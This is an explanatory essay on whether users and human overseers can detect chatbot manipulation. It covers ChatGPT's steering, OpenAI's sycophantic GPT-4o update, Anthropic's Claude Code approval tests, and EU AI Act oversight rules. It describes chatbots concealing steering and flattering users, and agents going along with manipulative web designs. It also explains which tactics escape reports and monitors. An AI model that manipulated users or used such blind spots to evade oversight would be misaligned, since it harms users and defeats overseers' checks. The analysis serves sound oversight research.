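Users can't report every attempt to steer them, because ordinary chatbots do it so often. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studied 825,000 exchanges from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. ChatGPT proposed where to take the conversation in about 43% of exchanges, and users followed its suggestion in 18.3%. Over the period studied, the share of conversations in which users followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Most of these suggestions were presumably harmless, such as offers to turn an answer into a table.

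### Will someone among many users notice?

Even if most people miss a manipulation, a popular chatbot has so many users that someone should notice. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 14.6% of readers who used the chatbot that concealed its steering reported bias. If 20 such readers judged independently, the chance that at least one would report it is:

1 − (1 − 0.146)^20 = 96%

But users would report an honest chatbot too. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, slightly below the 10.7% for Salvi and colleagues' neutral chatbot, the chance of at least one report from 20 users is 88%. With 100 users, at least one report is practically certain whether the chatbot is honest or manipulative, so a complaint by itself is almost no evidence of manipulation.

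What matters is whether one version of a chatbot attracts more reports than another. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level, a company needs about this many users in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two report rates. For rates of 14.6% and 10%, n is about 800. With the measured 10.7% instead of 10%, n rises to about 1,140, so Salvi and colleagues' groups of about 400 were too small to settle whether readers noticed the concealed steering. A large company could survey enough users in minutes.

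This calculation assumes that the company asks every user. If it waits for reports and only one suspicious user in 100 sends one, the report rates fall to 0.146% and 0.1%, and each group needs about 91,000 users, which is still feasible for a popular chatbot. A bigger problem is that people may be less willing to report subtle steering because they can't say what was wrong. If only 0.7% of those who suspected the concealing chatbot reported it, compared with 1% for the honest one, the report rates would be almost identical, and no realistic number of users would be enough to tell the two chatbots apart.

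Users may also share blind spots. Suppose that 73% of users notice the most obvious fifth of manipulations, and nobody notices the rest. The average detection rate is still 14.6%, but the chance that anyone notices a given manipulation is now about 20%, whether the chatbot has 20 users or 20 million. A chatbot that used only the unnoticed tactics would attract no more reports than an honest one.

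Manipulation aimed at a small group is also hard to detect. If a chatbot manipulates 1% of its users and treats the others honestly, the overall report rate rises only from 10% to 10.046%. Detecting that increase would take nearly 7 million users in each group, unless the company knew which users to compare. Comparing versions also can't reveal a bias that every version shares.

### When users liked the flattery

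User ratings can be misleading. Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted moral judgments that weren't their own, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. A thumbs-down may therefore help to identify advice that users regret, but not false beliefs they haven't recognized.

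OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and fuelled their anger. One of the changes rewarded the model in training for thumbs-up ratings from users. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

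The company's tests before the launch had mostly looked good:

- Automated tests of the model's behaviour found no serious problem, but none of the tests required for launch measured flattery.
- The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't specifically report flattery.

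Testers were uneasy about the update, but users approved of it, and OpenAI chose to launch it. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

So user reactions helped OpenAI identify the problem within days, although users in the earlier test had approved of the same model. The large number of users probably helped. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 had complained, OpenAI would have received 5,000 complaints. Users could also compare the new version with the previous week's. They would not have had such a clear contrast if the chatbot had become slightly more flattering each month.

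The flattery was also easy to see, and OpenAI had no apparent wish to keep it. The episode is therefore weak evidence that users would expose a chatbot that hid that it was steering them, or that a company profiting from the steering would respond to complaints. OpenAI later promised to add tests for flattery, let more volunteers try models before launch, and delay a launch over concerns about behaviour even when quantitative results looked good.

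### Are assigned overseers better?

An overseer has some advantages over a user. Checking is the overseer's job, and the employer can provide evidence that users never see, such as the system's instructions and records of its conversations with other people. An overseer who reads those records may notice that a chatbot recommends the same lender to everyone. The overseer's own relationship or savings also aren't at stake.

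Other differences favour the user. An overseer may work for the company that sells the system and have reason not to delay a launch. Users know their own circumstances, so they may recognise false claims about them. A user may also ask for advice only a few times a day, while an overseer may have to approve hundreds of actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives evidence of the effect of such repetition. Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, used to ask users for permission before running many commands, and they approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. To test how well people were checking, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated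 but not what the evaluation measured.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic gives the number of commands that only the tester or only the software blocked, and the numbers that both or neither blocked follow from the totals. Adding the human to the software would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. The testers and the software apparently tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some dangerous commands looked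 more ordinary than others. A company that assumes their mistakes are independent could therefore overestimate the benefit of adding a human overseer.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers weren't protecting their own code and may have cared less than real users. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands, so we can't calculate their d′ or the predictive value of a refusal. The experiment is good evidence that routine approval dulls attention, but it doesn't show how well overseers resist persuasion, because none of the commands came with an argument designed to win approval.

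Users seem to find permission requests tiresome enough to switch them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. But when Claude Code presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. They may just have wanted something different, so this isn't a detection rate, but it suggests that people think harder about a few substantial decisions than about a long series of small ones.

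There is some evidence that overseers help against manipulation itself. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied AI agents that used websites on people's behalf and encountered 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as preselected options and misleading questions. The agents often failed to recognise these designs, and sometimes recognised them but went along to finish the task. They avoided more of them when a person could watch and interrupt. However, overseeing was mentally demanding, and overseers tended to focus too narrowly and miss things elsewhere on the page. People who used the websites without an agent also fell for some of the designs, partly out of habit.

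### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

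*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the law. The Act requires providers to make awareness of the bias possible. But awareness alone may change little, just as warnings and labels hardly changed which books readers chose in Salvi and colleagues' study.

For systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each checker independently caught 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the pair would catch 25%. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same errors or if the second checker trusted the first.

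None of these duties applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will take effect on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Annex III includes systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that the rules for these systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them six days before that date. The amendment's text, published by the Council of the EU, refers to delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply. Chatbots that recommend novels or discuss a break-up will mostly fall outside these rules.

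Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 such policies and concludes that people can't do the oversight the policies ask of them. It also argues that requiring a human overseer can make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto the person who approved them. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval.

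One reply is that the AI Act requires effective oversight, not just a person who clicks "approve", so a system whose overseers catch one dangerous action in seven would break the law. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands a system well enough. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests taking guidance from the EU's data protection law, which has its own rules on human involvement. *How to Test for Compliance* considers the same idea but cites research suggesting that oversight requirements are especially hard to put into practice and test.

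Another reply is that overseers don't have to detect every problem themselves. Someone with the authority to stop a system is useful when the evidence comes from elsewhere, as when OpenAI withdrew its update. This seems right, but it only supports giving overseers the power to intervene. Green's objection still applies to rules that rely on a person noticing manipulation case by case, which people seem to do worst, judging by the detection rates.

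### What would work better

A company or regulator can often learn more by counting users' choices than by asking users whether they suspect manipulation. The table uses the same sample-size formula to compare two of Salvi and colleagues' chatbots with their neutral chatbot.

| Chatbot | Users needed per group, counting reports of bias | Users needed per group, counting choices of sponsored books |
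|---|---|---|
| Persuasive | about 160 | about 30 |
| Concealing | about 1,140 | about 180 |

Counting choices takes roughly one-sixth as many users and works even if none of them notices anything. An outcome audit like this could also compare a chatbot's recommendations with and without a sponsor's payment, or check whether the chatbot favours products that pay a commission.

However, an auditor has to know which outcome to measure. Salvi and colleagues knew which books they had sponsored, and warn that auditing is difficult without access to a system's aims and records. An auditor who tested 1,000 products for favouritism at the 5% significance level would expect about 50 false alarms even if the chatbot were honest, so any suspicious result would need a second test on new conversations.

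Audits of personal advice are harder still, because nobody can easily judge whether a user should have left a partner. Anthropic tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which older versions of Claude had flattered people. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was excessively agreeable about half as often as its predecessor. But Anthropic chose the test and one of its own models graded the answers, so an outside audit would provide stronger evidence.

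Users can compare the advice with a source that has no stake in it. People usually discover lies through outside information, and judges do better when a second advisor with the same evidence can challenge the first. But the people who most need an independent source may not have one. Only 22% of those who asked Claude for guidance mentioned another source of support, and some said they had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

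User reports are still worth collecting if someone checks them. At the rates for emotional advice, users would flag about 256 of the 10,000 conversations, and about 8 of those would be manipulative, compared with 2 or 3 in a random sample of the same size. If reviewers as accurate as the trained coders in *AI Watchdog* then read the flagged conversations, they would confirm about 7 manipulative ones and mislabel about 5 honest ones as manipulative. Nearly 60% of the confirmed reports would then be correct, compared with 3% of the unchecked ones, assuming that users and reviewers make independent mistakes. The other 93 manipulative conversations would still go undetected, so a lack of confirmed reports wouldn't show that a chatbot was honest.

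Reporting should take little effort and shouldn't require users to prove that the advisor meant to mislead them. A button labelled "this advice seemed one-sided" would let people report a doubt they can't explain. The company should also ask a random sample of users whether the advice seemed one-sided, because users who choose to report may differ from those who don't.

For overseers, the most useful evidence is a measured catch rate. An employer can plant known cases in ordinary work, as Anthropic did, and record how many the overseer catches and how many honest cases the overseer flags by mistake. The planted cases should be rare and should appear late in a shift as well as early, or the test will overstate the catch rate. There also have to be many of them, because an overseer who catches all of 10 planted cases could still miss a quarter of such cases in the long run. To show with 95%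 confidence that the true catch rate is at least 95%, the overseer would have to catch 59 in a row.

Planted cases can only test for kinds of manipulation that someone has already thought of. Outside testers can reduce this problem by inventing new ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did this for Anthropic's automated check by inserting attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. An employer could give human overseers the same kind of test to learn how often they catch unfamiliar tricks before relying on them to do so.
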